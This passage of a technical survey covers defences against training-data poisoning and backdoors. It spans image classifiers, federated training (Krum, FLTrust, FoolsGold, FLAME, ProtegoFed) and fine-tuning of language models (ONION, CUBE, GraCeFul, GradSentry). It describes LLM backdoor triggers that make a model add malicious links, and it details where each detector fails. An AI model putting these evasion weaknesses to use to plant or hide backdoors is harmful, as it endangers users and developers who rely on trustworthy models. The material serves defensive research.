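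SEVER's guarantee concerns the loss on genuine data, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor. A backdoored model performs well on genuine data, and once it has fully learned the backdoor samples, their gradients are tiny. SEVER is better suited to attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested it against such attacks on a spam filter with 4,137 training emails and 5,116 features. With 1% poisoned data, the error under the worst attack was 7.3%, compared with 3% without an attack. The other defences, which scored emails by distance from the mean, loss or gradient size, had worst-case errors of 13.4–20.5%.

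With 3% poison, SEVER's error rose to 13.5% because it had stopped after two rounds. The model classified some of the poisoned emails correctly, so their gradients were zero and the filter could not detect them. Once SEVER removed other poisoned emails, the model began to misclassify the undetected ones and their scores rose. A third round brought the worst error down to 7.4%.

In a second test, the model predicted how strongly drug molecules act on proteins. When the researchers planted only a few outliers, training with any of the filters gave a lower error than training on the original data. They attribute this to natural outliers in the original data, which the filters also removed.

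In the experiments, SEVER removed a fixed share of samples in each round, based on the true amount of poison, instead of continuing until the variance was low enough. The guarantee does not cover this simplified version. The method also assumes that clean gradients don't vary much in any one direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real datasets often have a few directions of high variance, which could hide poison just as they do in representations.

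Each round requires one training run plus the search for v. This takes little compute for a spam filter, but with 50,000 samples and ten million parameters, the gradient matrix has 500 billion entries. A defender can shrink the matrix by using only the last layer's gradients. With ten classes and representations of 512 numbers, each gradient then has 5,120 entries.

### Isolated gradients

Clean-label attacks on single inputs produce a different pattern. For a model to mistake one fish for a dog, the average gradient of the planted dog photographs has to match the gradient the fish would produce if it were labelled "dog". Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, found that only a few of the planted images produce this match. In an attack on CIFAR-10 with 500 planted images, about 8% of them were enough for the attack to succeed when the researchers trained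 the whole network. When they trained only the last layer, the figure was about 90%, because the attacker had a much simpler gradient to match.

During training, the gradients of these effective images move away from the rest of their class. The gradients also differ from one another, because each image starts from a different photograph and its gradient changes in its own way. The paper's method, EPIC, detects this isolation. At intervals, it chooses a set of typical samples in each class, called medoids, and assigns every other sample to the medoid with the most similar gradient. It then drops any medoid with no samples assigned to it.

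EPIC needs neither clean data nor a clean model. Yang and colleagues report that it was 6.9 times as fast as the best earlier defence, with similar accuracy and a similar attack success rate. Dropping the samples with the highest loss worked much less well, because the effective poisoned images did not have unusually high losses.

The 8% figure also suggests that EPIC can stop an attack without finding every planted image, so its low recall in the tests of SAGE may matter less. Its bigger problem in those tests was the number of clean images it discarded.

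### Influence functions

Someone who has already seen a model make a suspicious prediction can try to trace it back to the training data. Influence functions estimate how a small increase in the weight of training sample x would change the trained parameters. As *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* explains, the estimate is −H⁻¹∇ℓ(x), where ∇ℓ(x) is the sample's gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Multiplying by the gradient at a test input t gives the effect on the loss there:

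−∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x)

A large negative value means that x helped produce the suspicious prediction. The Hessian of a model with ten million parameters has 100 trillion entries, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes a loss surface with a simple shape, which deep networks don't have.

Influence estimates are poor at finding poison in deep networks. In a CIFAR-10 test in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022), only 2 of 20 poisoned images were among the 190 with the highest influence. More accurate estimates would not have solved the problem, because retraining the model with one poisoned image left out often made little more difference than leaving out a correct one. The other 19 were probably enough to keep the attack working. *Delta-Influence* (2024) also found that applying existing influence functions directly fails to identify poison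 in deep networks.

A simpler approach drops the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly. For the last layer, the product of the gradients of samples a and b is

((pₐ − yₐ) · (p_b − y_b)) × (hₐ · h_b)

The dot product of two samples' gradients is large when the model makes similar errors on both samples and represents them similarly. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) tested several scores on two image datasets. All of them worked on plain handwritten digits, but only two approaches worked on the harder dataset: TracIn, which adds up these dot products over training, and the angle between the gradients. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions identified the poison well when there was one trigger, but got much worse as the number of triggers grew. Comparing representations was simpler and more accurate.

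All these methods must start from a suspicious prediction. *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph* (2021) avoids this by estimating how training samples influence one another. Poisoned samples that share a trigger should affect each other strongly, so the method searches for a group whose members have high average influence on one another. The drawback is the number of pairs, about 1.25 billion for 50,000 samples.

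### Activation gradients

The gradients discussed so far are taken with respect to the parameters, and they shrink as the model learns a sample. Yuan and colleagues instead computed the gradient of the pre-softmax score z of a sample's label with respect to the activations at some layer. This gradient does not include the prediction error p − y, so it needn't vanish when the model has learned the trigger.

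For the representation just before the last layer, this gradient is the label's row of W, which is the same for every sample in the class. The method therefore has to use earlier layers. There, a stop sign with a sticker and a real speed-limit sign may have similar activations, but the model reached them from very different images. Yuan and colleagues expected the gradients to point in different directions, and measured this as follows:

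1. Train a network on the suspect data. For every sample and layer, compute the activation gradient and average it over all positions in each feature map, which leaves one number per map.
2. In each class, take a verified clean sample as the reference. Find the suspect sample whose gradient makes the largest angle with the reference's gradient.
3. For each sample, let α be the angle to the reference and β the angle to the farthest sample. The spread of the class is the square root of the average of (cos α − cos β)². It is 0 if all the gradients point the same way and can reach 2 if they split into opposite directions.
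4. Compare the spreads across classes, using the median and the median distance from it. Choose the layer where one class stands out most, and treat any class above a threshold as attacked.
5. In those classes, score each sample by s = (1 − cos β) / ((1 − cos β) + (1 − cos α)) and remove those below 0.05. Find the new farthest sample and repeat until the distribution of scores settles.

The score s is close to 1 for samples near the clean reference and close to 0 for those near the farthest sample. Suppose the farthest sample is at 90° to the reference. A sample 80° from the reference and 10° from the farthest sample scores 0.02, so the detector removes it. A sample 30° from the reference and 60° from the farthest sample scores 0.79, so the detector keeps it. The detector needs several rounds because each one removes only the samples close to the current farthest sample.

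With ten clean samples per class, the detector had an average recall of 96.7% and a false positive rate of 0.2% across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. These included two all-to-all attacks, in which no class stands out. For such cases, Yuan and colleagues added a fixed limit on the spread. With only one clean sample per class, recall was still above 90% on many of the attacks. Computing gradients at every layer takes the most computation and could be slow for large models.

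Most of these tests used a poisoning rate of 10%. At 0.5%, the detector, AGPD, still had a recall of around 90% for most attacks. But it did much worse when Yang and colleagues compared it with SCR at rates of mostly 1% or 5%.

### Strengthening the backdoor before looking for it

Weak backdoors are hard for most of these detectors to find because they barely change the model. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, measured how much a trigger changed the activity of the neurons most sensitive to it. The larger the change, the better existing detectors separated poisoned from clean samples, with a correlation of 0.71.

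Their solution was to make the backdoor stronger. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ with a low loss L. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for parameters whose loss stays low even after the worst small change δ:

minimise over θ: max L(θ + δ), for all ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

At each step, the training program moves the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. Computing two gradients per step instead of one about doubles the computation needed for training. In the experiments, this method increased the trigger's effect on the most sensitive neurons and often reduced it on the others.

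The defender then runs an existing detector on the new model's representations. Sharpness-aware training also made clean samples more varied, so Zhang and colleagues rescale the features before detection, using a covariance matrix estimated from verified clean samples and others that appear clean. The table gives recall, then the false positive rate, each averaged over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%.

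| Detector | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Beatrix | 14% / 5.0% | 99% / 2.7% |
| Activation clustering | 68% / 3.2% | 97% / 7.2% |
| Spectral signatures | 59% / 3.7% | 83% / 2.4% |
| SPECTRE | 42% / 6.0% | 72% / 4.2% |
| SCAn | 84% / 1.1% | 87% / 1.1% |

Part of the improvement comes from the rescaling. For Beatrix, on an attack that blends a faint image into each picture, rescaling alone raised recall from 5% to 27%, the new training method alone raised it to 80%, and the two together to almost 100%. The tests used 250 clean images per class, equivalent to 5% of the training set, far more than most of the other detectors need.

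The approach can only strengthen a backdoor that the model has begun to learn. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, average recall stayed below 60%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recall was low because the backdoor had not fully formed. The attacks succeeded only 32% of the time at that rate, so many of the missed samples had done little damage.

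## Screening updates from participants in federated training

Most of the detectors described so far need access to the training samples. In federated training, the samples stay with the participants, and the server receives only their model updates. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google has trained next-word prediction for its Android keyboard this way and that more than ten drug companies have used the approach for drug discovery.

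### How the server combines updates

Each round of federated training has three steps:

1. The server sends the current model's parameters w to all the participants or a selection of them.
2. Each participant i trains the model on its own data, which gives new parameters wᵢ, and sends back the update gᵢ = wᵢ − w.
3. The server combines the updates into one and uses it to change w. The standard rule, federated averaging, takes their average and gives more weight to participants with more samples.

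Averaging participants' updates offers no protection against an attacker. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that one participant who knows the other updates can set the average to any value. Suppose the updates are single numbers, all five participants have equal weight, and the four honest updates add up to 5. An attacker who wants an average of −3 sends −20, which brings the total to −15.

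Attackers can also succeed with less conspicuous updates. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) trained a digit classifier with ten honest participants, each holding images of a different digit. They added fake participants whose images of 1s carried the label 7. The model classified 36% of 1s as 7s with one fake participant and 96% with two. Only one honest participant had any 1s, so the two fake participants outweighed it. Accuracy on the other digits fell by less than two percentage points.

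### What an alarm identifies

An alarm about an update identifies the participant and the round, but not which samples are poisoned. Suppose a hospital has 20,000 records, including 50 poisoned ones inserted by an outsider. If the server excludes the hospital, it also loses the 19,950 good records. Someone inside the hospital would have to find the 50, for example by scoring per-sample gradients, and the server can't check that they did it honestly.

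An attacker who controls a participant can write a harmful update directly, leaving no poisoned samples to find. Cao and colleagues call this local model poisoning. The attacker can also train on poisoned data and then multiply the resulting update by a large factor, so that averaging it with other participants' updates doesn't cancel its effect.

### Krum and distance to other updates

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which selects an update with close neighbours. Two attackers together could defeat the simpler rule of selecting the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One sends an extreme update that pulls the average far from the honest updates, and the other sends exactly that average, which always has the smallest total.

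Krum avoids this by ignoring the most distant updates. With n participants, of whom the server assumes at most f are malicious, it works as follows:

1. For each update, compute the squared distance to every other update.
2. Add up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances. The sum is the update's anomaly score.
3. Use the update with the lowest score as the combined update for the round.

A variant called Multi-Krum discards the f updates with the highest scores and averages the rest.

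Suppose there are five participants, with one assumed attacker among them, and each update is a single number. Each score is then the sum of 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 squared distances. The honest updates are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, where the 2.0 comes from a participant with unusual but valid data. The malicious update is 1.2.

| Update | Source | Two nearest updates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | honest | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
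| 1.0 | honest | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.1 | honest | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.2 | malicious | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 2.0 | honest, unusual data | 1.2 and 1.1 | 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45 |

The malicious update gets the same score as an ordinary honest update, while the honest outlier, 2.0, scores 29 times as high. Krum uses 1.0 or 1.1, so the participant with unusual data has no influence on the round. Multi-Krum discards the outlier and averages the rest, which gives 1.05. The four honest updates average 1.25 and all five average 1.24, so in this case filtering moves the result further from the honest average than the attack does.

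### Why differing data is the central difficulty

Krum is guaranteed to choose an update that points, on average, in roughly the right direction, under certain conditions. With f attackers among n participants, one condition is that 2f + 2 < n, so five participants can include one attacker. Another is that the honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution, which is realistic for machines in a data centre that all sample from one pool. Blanchard and colleagues even list biased local data, along with stalled processes, among the failures that a robust rule should withstand.

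Such bias is normal in federated training. A children's hospital sees different patients from a veterans' hospital, and the model should learn from both. Fung and colleagues found that Multi-Krum performed especially badly when participants held different data. The honest updates varied widely and the fake participants' updates were close together, so Multi-Krum removed honest participants.

Honest updates vary somewhat even when participants have similar data, because each participant trains on a random batch. Krum's guarantee also holds only if this noise is small. With 100 participants and 20 attackers, the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient must be less than about 1/36 of the gradient's length. Larger batches reduce the noise. Krum may still work when this condition isn't met, but the guarantee no longer applies.

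Differences between participants' data also cause problems for newer methods. *ProDiGy* (2025) tested several robust rules on CIFAR-10 with ten participants, three of them malicious. Training for several steps per round and smoothing updates over time made the rules more robust when participants had similar data, but neither change consistently helped when the data differed, because the honest updates were too dissimilar.

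### Rounds with too many attackers

A server that picks only some participants each round may pick too many attackers by chance. If 30 of 100 participants are malicious and the server chooses ten at random, about 35% of rounds will include four or more attackers, but Krum's guarantee holds only for three or fewer. About 4% of rounds will have a malicious majority, so the chance of at least one such round in 100 is 98%.

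*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) points out that no rule can reliably separate honest from malicious updates in such a round using only that round's updates. A round can also have too few participants for Krum-style guarantees to hold. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that these guarantees depend on the number of participants active in each round. With four participants, Krum's guarantee does not hold if even one is an attacker.

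### FLTrust and the server's own update

A server with some trusted data doesn't have to rely on a majority. In FLTrust, the defence proposed by Cao and colleagues, the server collects a small clean dataset and trains on it each round, as a participant would. It then uses its own update g₀ to judge the others:

1. Compute the cosine of the angle between each client update gᵢ and g₀. If it is negative, replace it with zero. The result is the trust score TSᵢ.
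2. Rescale every client update to the length of g₀.
3. Average the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores:

g = Σᵢ TSᵢ (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ / Σᵢ TSᵢ

An update at 60° to the server's update gets a weight of 0.5, and one at 90° or more gets no weight. Rescaling the updates stops attackers from gaining influence by sending very long ones.

Cao and colleagues used fewer than 100 trusted samples. On handwritten digits, FLTrust kept the error rate at 4% under every attack they tried, even when 60% of participants were malicious and worked together. An attack designed against Krum raised the error rate of a model trained with Krum from 10% to 90%. Every participant in these tests had a similar mix of digits, but Cao and colleagues also tested FLTrust when the mixes differed more.

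The trust score alone is a weak test for a carefully designed backdoor. Suppose an attacker's update has a normal part in the same direction as g₀ and a backdoor part at right angles to it and half as long. The cosine between the update and g₀ is 0.89, so the update keeps most of its weight. However, the attacker can't enlarge the update, so averaging it with many honest updates dilutes the backdoor part.

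FLTrust also needs trusted data that resemble the participants' data as a whole. If the server's samples include none from children, an honest update from a children's hospital may get a low trust score. Cao and colleagues found that the method works well as long as the trusted data don't differ too much from the participants' overall data.

### FoolsGold and suspicious similarity

Krum penalises updates that are far from the rest. FoolsGold, the defence proposed by Fung and colleagues, penalises updates that are too similar. Participants with different data should send different updates, while fake participants with a shared goal should keep pushing the model in the same direction. The full method has five steps:

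1. Add up all the updates that each participant has sent so far.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of totals, giving more weight to the parameters that matter most to the model's output.
3. Find each participant's highest similarity to any other participant.
4. Reduce the penalty for participants who resemble an attacker by accident. If A resembles B, but B's highest similarity is greater than A's, multiply the similarity that counts against A by the ratio of the two highest values.
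5. Give each participant a weight between 0 and 1, lower for higher similarity, and multiply its update by that weight.

For example, two fake participants may have a similarity of 0.98 to each other, while an honest participant is most similar to one of the fakes, with a similarity of 0.4. Step 4 reduces the honest participant's value to 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.98, or about 0.16. The two fakes get no weight, and the honest participant keeps its full weight if no other participant has a lower value.

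FoolsGold doesn't need to know the number of attackers. It stopped an attack with 990 fake participants and ten honest ones. In tests with five fake participants, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time, whether honest participants held data from separate classes or a similar mix of classes. Most of Fung and colleagues' experiments used a version without the history in step 1 or the weighting in step 2.

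The method did worst against a lone attacker, because there were no accomplices with similar updates. In one such test, on network traffic, it penalised an honest participant for resembling the attacker. Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with a method such as Multi-Krum that can handle a small number of attackers.

### FLAME's clustering, clipping and noise

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, assumed that a filter would miss some malicious updates. An attacker who controls a participant can make its update as close to the honest ones as necessary, although this usually weakens the attack. FLAME therefore filters out the most deviant updates and tries to neutralise the rest:

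1. Compute the angle between every pair of local models and cluster the models with HDBSCAN, the density-based algorithm that FLARE also uses. Require a cluster to contain more than half the participants, and exclude everyone outside it.
2. Compute the length of every update and take the median. Shorten any remaining update that is longer than this, a step called clipping.
3. Average the clipped updates and add random noise to every parameter, in proportion to the median length.

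If fewer than half the participants are malicious, attackers can't push the median update length above that of the longest honest update. Noise can erase a weak backdoor, but too much damages the model. In a test on traffic from household devices with 40 attackers among 100 participants, noise alone removed the backdoor only at a level that cut accuracy to 54%. After clustering and clipping, a tenth as much noise removed it, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

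Nguyen and colleagues compared several defences against an attacker who trains a backdoored model while keeping it close to honest ones. The table shows the attack success rate, then the accuracy on ordinary inputs. Predicting the next word is hard, so accuracy on that task was only 22.7% even without an attack.

| Defence | Next-word prediction | CIFAR-10 | Device traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 22.6% | 82% / 89.8% | 100% / 100% |
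| Krum | 100% / 9.6% | 100% / 56.7% | 100% / 84.0% |
| FoolsGold | 0% / 22.5% | 100% / 52.3% | 100% / 99.2% |
| Median of each parameter | 0% / 22.0% | 0% / 50.1% | 0% / 87.7% |
| Clipping and noise only | 14% / 18.9% | 0% / 78.9% | 15% / 82.3% |
| FLAME | 0% / 22.3% | 0% / 91.9% | 0% / 99.8% |

FoolsGold worked on next-word prediction, where each participant had posts from different Reddit users. It failed on CIFAR-10, where participants had similar random selections of images. This failure conflicts with Fung and colleagues' finding that FoolsGold also works when participants have similar data. The two teams used different attacks, and Fung and colleagues didn't consider an attacker who scales up updates.

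FLAME's filter requires most participants to be honest. When more than half the participants were malicious, the large cluster consisted mostly of poisoned models and the defence failed.

### FLDetector and consistency over time

In *FLDetector* (2022), the server predicts each participant's next update from its previous one, correcting for how far the shared model has moved since. It estimates this correction from earlier rounds. The server treats a participant as suspect if its actual updates differ from the predictions over several rounds.

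An honest participant keeps training on the same data, so its updates should change gradually as the model changes. An attacker who invents updates to suit each round is likely to be less consistent. Checking for this consistency doesn't require participants to resemble one another. But *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) found that defences used during training, including FLDetector, had limited effect when participants' data differed greatly.

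Jia and colleagues argue that FLDetector also cannot detect a participant who poisons its data but then trains as instructed. The participant's updates are as consistent as anyone else's because they come from a fixed dataset and the normal procedure. A hospital whose records an outsider had poisoned would pass the test for the same reason.

### How often defences exclude honest participants

Excluding honest participants can strengthen an attack. In the CIFAR-10 test by Nguyen and colleagues, the attack succeeded 82% of the time with no defence and 100% with Krum or FoolsGold. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these defences removed many honest updates and too few malicious ones, so the malicious share of the remaining updates rose.

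FLAME excluded few honest participants when the attack was easy to see. In a test with 40 attackers among 100 participants, 95% of those it excluded were malicious and everyone it kept was honest, so it wrongly excluded about two of the 60 honest participants.

By contrast, FLAME excluded mostly honest participants when 80 attackers among 200 participants each used a different amount of poisoned data, so that their updates blended in with the honest ones. It removed roughly 80 of the 120 honest participants and kept nearly all the attackers. Only 6% of those it excluded were malicious, so a server that assumed excluded participants were attackers would usually have been wrong. The noise still cut the attack success rate to zero.

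Other detectors have the same problem as FLAME. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often mistake honest participants for malicious ones, especially when some attackers want to cause a specific error and others want to lower overall accuracy.

### Tracing a wrong prediction to participants

Honest participants can also look guilty when a server investigates an attack after training. Jia and colleagues' method, FLForensics, starts from an input that the finished model got wrong. During training, the server stores the shared model and all the client updates from selected rounds. It later scores each participant by

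sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ)ᵀ gᵢ,ₜ

Here x is the misclassified input, y is the wrong label, wₜ is the model in round t, gᵢ,ₜ is the participant's update in that round, and αₜ is the step size. A high score means the participant's updates moved the model towards the wrong answer. The score resembles TracIn but uses participant updates instead of the gradients of individual samples.

Suppose the model labels a photograph of a dog with a trigger as "cat". Like the attacker, a participant with thousands of genuine cat photographs will have a high score, because its updates make the model more likely to answer "cat" for any input. FLForensics therefore computes a second score, s′ᵢ, for an input labeled "cat" that lacks the trigger, such as a real cat photograph or random noise. The participant with many cat photographs scores high on both, while the attacker scores high mainly on the first.

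FLForensics clusters the participants by their two scores and sets aside the clusters with a negative average on the first. It then computes the ratio of the second score to the first and treats clusters with an unusually low ratio as malicious. Jia and colleagues proved that malicious participants should have lower ratios than honest ones with positive scores. The proof assumes that the loss changes roughly linearly over one update and that each side's updates serve its own goal better than the other side's do. They also report accurate results on four image datasets and one text dataset, in settings where most defences used during training had failed.

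### ProtegoFed and poison spread across honest participants

The tests of updates all look for differences between participants, so they can fail if every participant has some poisoned data. In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in the fine-tuning of language models. In their scenario, several companies train a shared model on conversations collected from their users, some of whom plant poisoned examples. Every company is honest, but each company's update contains part of the backdoor.

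One study divided each of four question-answering datasets among 25 participants and poisoned 10% of each participant's data. It tested four triggers: a set of rare tokens, a fixed sentence, a combination of words in different parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style. Each trigger was meant to make the model add an invitation to click a malicious link. With Krum as the defence, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time in 12 of the 16 combinations of dataset and trigger.

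Participants could each run a sample detector on their own data, but a small dataset gives it little to work with. One gradient-based detector that had worked well on pooled data found only 47–79% of the poison when ten participants used it separately. ProtegoFed instead lets participants share a summary of what their clean data look like. It runs once, before training:

1. Each participant computes per-sample gradients for one small matrix in the model's last layer. The matrix belongs to a LoRA module, a small set of added parameters that participants train while the rest of the model stays fixed.
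2. It applies a cosine transform, which rewrites each gradient as a sum of waves. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned samples to differ here, because a model learns to give one fixed reply to a trigger faster than it learns many different replies.
3. It reduces the results to two dimensions and clusters them with two algorithms, keeping the result with the higher silhouette score. If both scores are low, it treats all the data as clean for now.
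4. It sends the server the average of its largest cluster, computed before the reduction to two dimensions.
5. The server clusters these averages and sends everyone the average of the largest group.
6. Each participant adds this shared average to its own data as an extra point, clusters again, and keeps only the samples in the same cluster as that point.

The last two steps help participants whose data are mostly poisoned, because their largest cluster contains the wrong samples. In one test, 40% of participants had 10% poisoned data. The others had 70%, half of them from one attacker and half from another. Recall was 11% without the shared average and 99% with it.

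In the 16 main tests, ProtegoFed had a recall of 92–100% and cut the attack success rate to zero. It also worked on models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Its precision was more variable. In the test with the lowest recall, about a quarter of the samples it removed were clean. In a harder test with unevenly spread poison, its F1 score on one dataset was 71%, which implies that more than two-fifths of the removed samples were clean. Losing clean data did the model little harm. On datasets without poison, ProtegoFed lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

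ProtegoFed fails if most of every participant's data is poisoned, because the shared average then represents poisoned data. It also relies on participants to report their averages honestly and delete the samples it flags. Zhao and colleagues suggest using ProtegoFed to deal with poisoned data alongside a defence that screens updates to deal with malicious participants.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

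Keeping data on a phone or in a hospital doesn't make it completely private, because someone who sees an update can sometimes reconstruct the samples used to compute it. Secure aggregation prevents this by hiding individual updates from the server. In a common version, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number. One adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel when the server sums the updates.

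With secure aggregation, the server in the Krum example would see only that the five updates add up to 6.2. It could not compute the distances between them or identify the participant who sent 2.0. FLTrust, FoolsGold, FLAME and FLDetector have the same problem, since each needs to compare individual updates. Fung and colleagues state that they assume secure aggregation is not in use. FLForensics needs the server to store individual updates as well as see them.

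Nguyen and colleagues proposed a version of FLAME that screens participants' updates while keeping them private. It uses secure multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a result together without any of them seeing the inputs. Running the filter this way takes much more computation.

ProtegoFed instead screens the data before training. It never inspects the updates, so in principle participants could still hide them with secure aggregation. The server would see only one average per participant, which does not correspond to any real sample. However, with the updates hidden, the server could not detect a participant who ignored the screening and sent a malicious update.

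## Screening text used to train language models

A developer who gathers text in one place can inspect every sample, unlike the server in federated training. But many of the detectors described earlier rely on classes, which a language model's replies don't have. A request can have thousands of acceptable replies, so a label check has no single right answer to compare with. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) also notes that a classifier outputs a few probabilities per input, while a language model outputs a long list of token scores for every position in its reply. Defences that rely on a classifier's short output therefore don't transfer to language models.

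Pretraining datasets are also far larger than any image dataset discussed so far. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents to backdoor a language model. If a corpus of a billion documents contains that many, a filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% flags about a million clean documents along with any poisoned ones it catches.

Poisoned text can be ordinary prose. A trigger can be a common sentence, a grammatical structure or a writing style, and the reply the attacker wants may contain nothing objectionable.

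### Unusual words and perplexity

Many early attacks on text used rare, meaningless words such as "cf" as triggers. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed finding them by the perplexity of a sentence, as measured by GPT-2, a small public language model. If a sentence has perplexity p₀, the score of its word i is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where pᵢ is the perplexity after deleting that word. A misplaced word makes a sentence hard to predict, so deleting it lowers the perplexity sharply and gives a high score.

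In one film review, the trigger "mn" in the middle of a phrase about a society in transition scored 149. However, "soccer" scored 87 in a harmless review that praised a film's soccer action, because GPT-2 gave the word a low probability there.

ONION cleans the inputs to a trained model by deleting every word that scores above a threshold. On film reviews with rare-word triggers, it deleted 76% of the trigger words, and 56% of the words it deleted from poisoned reviews were triggers. It also deleted an average of 0.63 words per clean review, mostly rare words. A defender screening training data needs one score per sample. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) uses the same test to produce one, treating a large change in perplexity after a deletion as a sign of poison.

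ONION is much weaker when the trigger is a fluent sentence. In tests on film reviews with BERT, a language model often used for classification, it cut the attack success rate by 60 percentage points when the triggers were rare words, but by only 24 when the trigger was a fixed sentence. Each word in such a sentence fits its neighbours, so deleting any one of them changes little.

When a filter scores the whole text, a poisoned version can look more predictable than the original. In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues measured how different triggers changed the perplexity of short film reviews. Adding rare words raised it by 413 on average, and changing the writing style raised it by 228. Adding a fixed sentence lowered it by 142, and rewriting the review to fit a set grammatical structure lowered it by 167. A filter that removed the least predictable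 reviews would tend to keep the last two kinds.

ONION also did badly when *GradSentry* tested it on a fine-tuned language model that answers questions. The attack success rate stayed at 83% or more in 11 of 16 tests, and accuracy on clean questions fell by 8 to 25 percentage points.

### Clustering representations and gradients

CUBE, a detector by Cui and colleagues, looks for groups of similar samples instead of odd words. It trains a model on the suspect data, records the model's representation of each sample, reduces the representations to fewer dimensions and clusters them with HDBSCAN, as FLARE does.

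Wu and colleagues tested CUBE on four question-answering datasets with a poisoning rate of 10%. It found every poisoned sample, but its F1 score was only 25–70%. In a typical case, with 500 poisoned samples among 5,000, an F1 score of 39% means that CUBE removed about 1,550 clean samples along with the 500 poisoned ones. The clean samples had formed two distant clusters, and so had the poisoned ones, which made it hard to tell which clusters to remove. On one dataset, losing so much clean data lowered the model's accuracy from 47% to 38%.

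Wu and colleagues' own detector, GraCeFul, clusters gradients. Like ProtegoFed, it relies on a model learning one fixed piece of text faster than many different answers. Wu and colleagues expected this difference to show in the per-sample gradients, even before fine-tuning. GraCeFul has five steps:

1. For each sample, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of the model's output layer, which turns a representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary.
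2. Apply the same cosine transform as ProtegoFed and keep only the slowest waves, which make up 1/64 of the result.
3. Reduce what remains to 32 numbers per sample, using the directions in which the samples vary most.
4. Split the samples into two clusters according to the angles between these short vectors.
5. Discard the smaller cluster.

On three of the four datasets, GraCeFul removed 98–100% of the poisoned samples and almost no clean ones. On the fourth, WebQA, it removed 87–89% of the poisoned samples. The attack success rate fell to zero in every test, even though as many as 43 of WebQA's 340 poisoned samples stayed in the training set. In the one test that Wu and colleagues timed, filtering took 40 minutes, compared with 114 for CUBE and 252 for fine-tuning without any defence.

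The result depends heavily on which layer supplies the gradients. When Wu and colleagues took the gradients from the first attention layer instead of the output layer, the attacks still succeeded 60–99% of the time.

The last step assumes that poisoned samples are a minority. If they make up more than half of the dataset, GraCeFul discards the clean samples and trains the model on the poisoned ones. The method always produces two clusters, so it removes samples even from a dataset with no poisoned samples.

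### GradSentry and the spread of a gradient

GradSentry starts from the same output-layer gradient but gives each sample a score of its own, without clustering. For a classifier, the last-layer gradient was the prediction error times the representation, (p − y)hᵀ. A language model makes a prediction for every token, so the gradient for a sample adds up one such product per token:

G = Σₜ (pₜ − yₜ)hₜᵀ

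Here pₜ holds the model's probabilities for the token at position t, yₜ marks the actual token, and hₜ is the model's representation at that position.

A singular value decomposition splits the matrix G into separate directions of change and gives each one a strength, called its singular value. If all the tokens ask for much the same change to the weights, one singular value is far larger than the others. If they ask for unrelated changes, several singular values are of similar size. GradSentry measures which of these is the case:

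1. Compute G for one sample and keep the first eighth of its rows and of its columns, to save computation.
2. Find the k largest singular values, σ₁ to σₖ. The default is k = 16, which captures almost all of the gradient's strength.
3. Divide each singular value by their sum, which gives shares q₁ to qₖ that add up to 1.
4. Compute the normalised entropy of the shares:

H = −(q₁ log q₁ + … + qₖ log qₖ) / log k

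The score is 0 if one direction has all the strength and 1 if every direction has the same strength. A high score marks the sample as suspect.

For example, if a sample's gradient has four singular values in the proportion 9, 1, 0, 0, their shares of the total are 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0. With natural logarithms, the first two shares contribute 0.095 and 0.230, and the zeros contribute nothing. Dividing the total of 0.325 by log 4, or 1.386, gives a score of 0.23. If a second sample's singular values are in the proportion 4, 3, 2, 1, the contributions are 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230. They total 1.280, which gives a score of 0.92. Multiplying all the singular values by ten would change neither score because the shares would stay the same, so the score depends on the gradient's shape but not its size.

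*GradSentry* attributes the high scores of poisoned samples to their having to teach the model both the normal task and the link between the trigger and the attacker's text, which spreads the gradient over more directions. The length and variety of the reply may be a simpler explanation. A sum of T products has at most T nonzero singular values, so if the loss covers only the reply, the gradient of a two-token answer spans at most two directions. Adding an unrelated phrase to a short answer makes it longer and more varied, which alone could raise the score.

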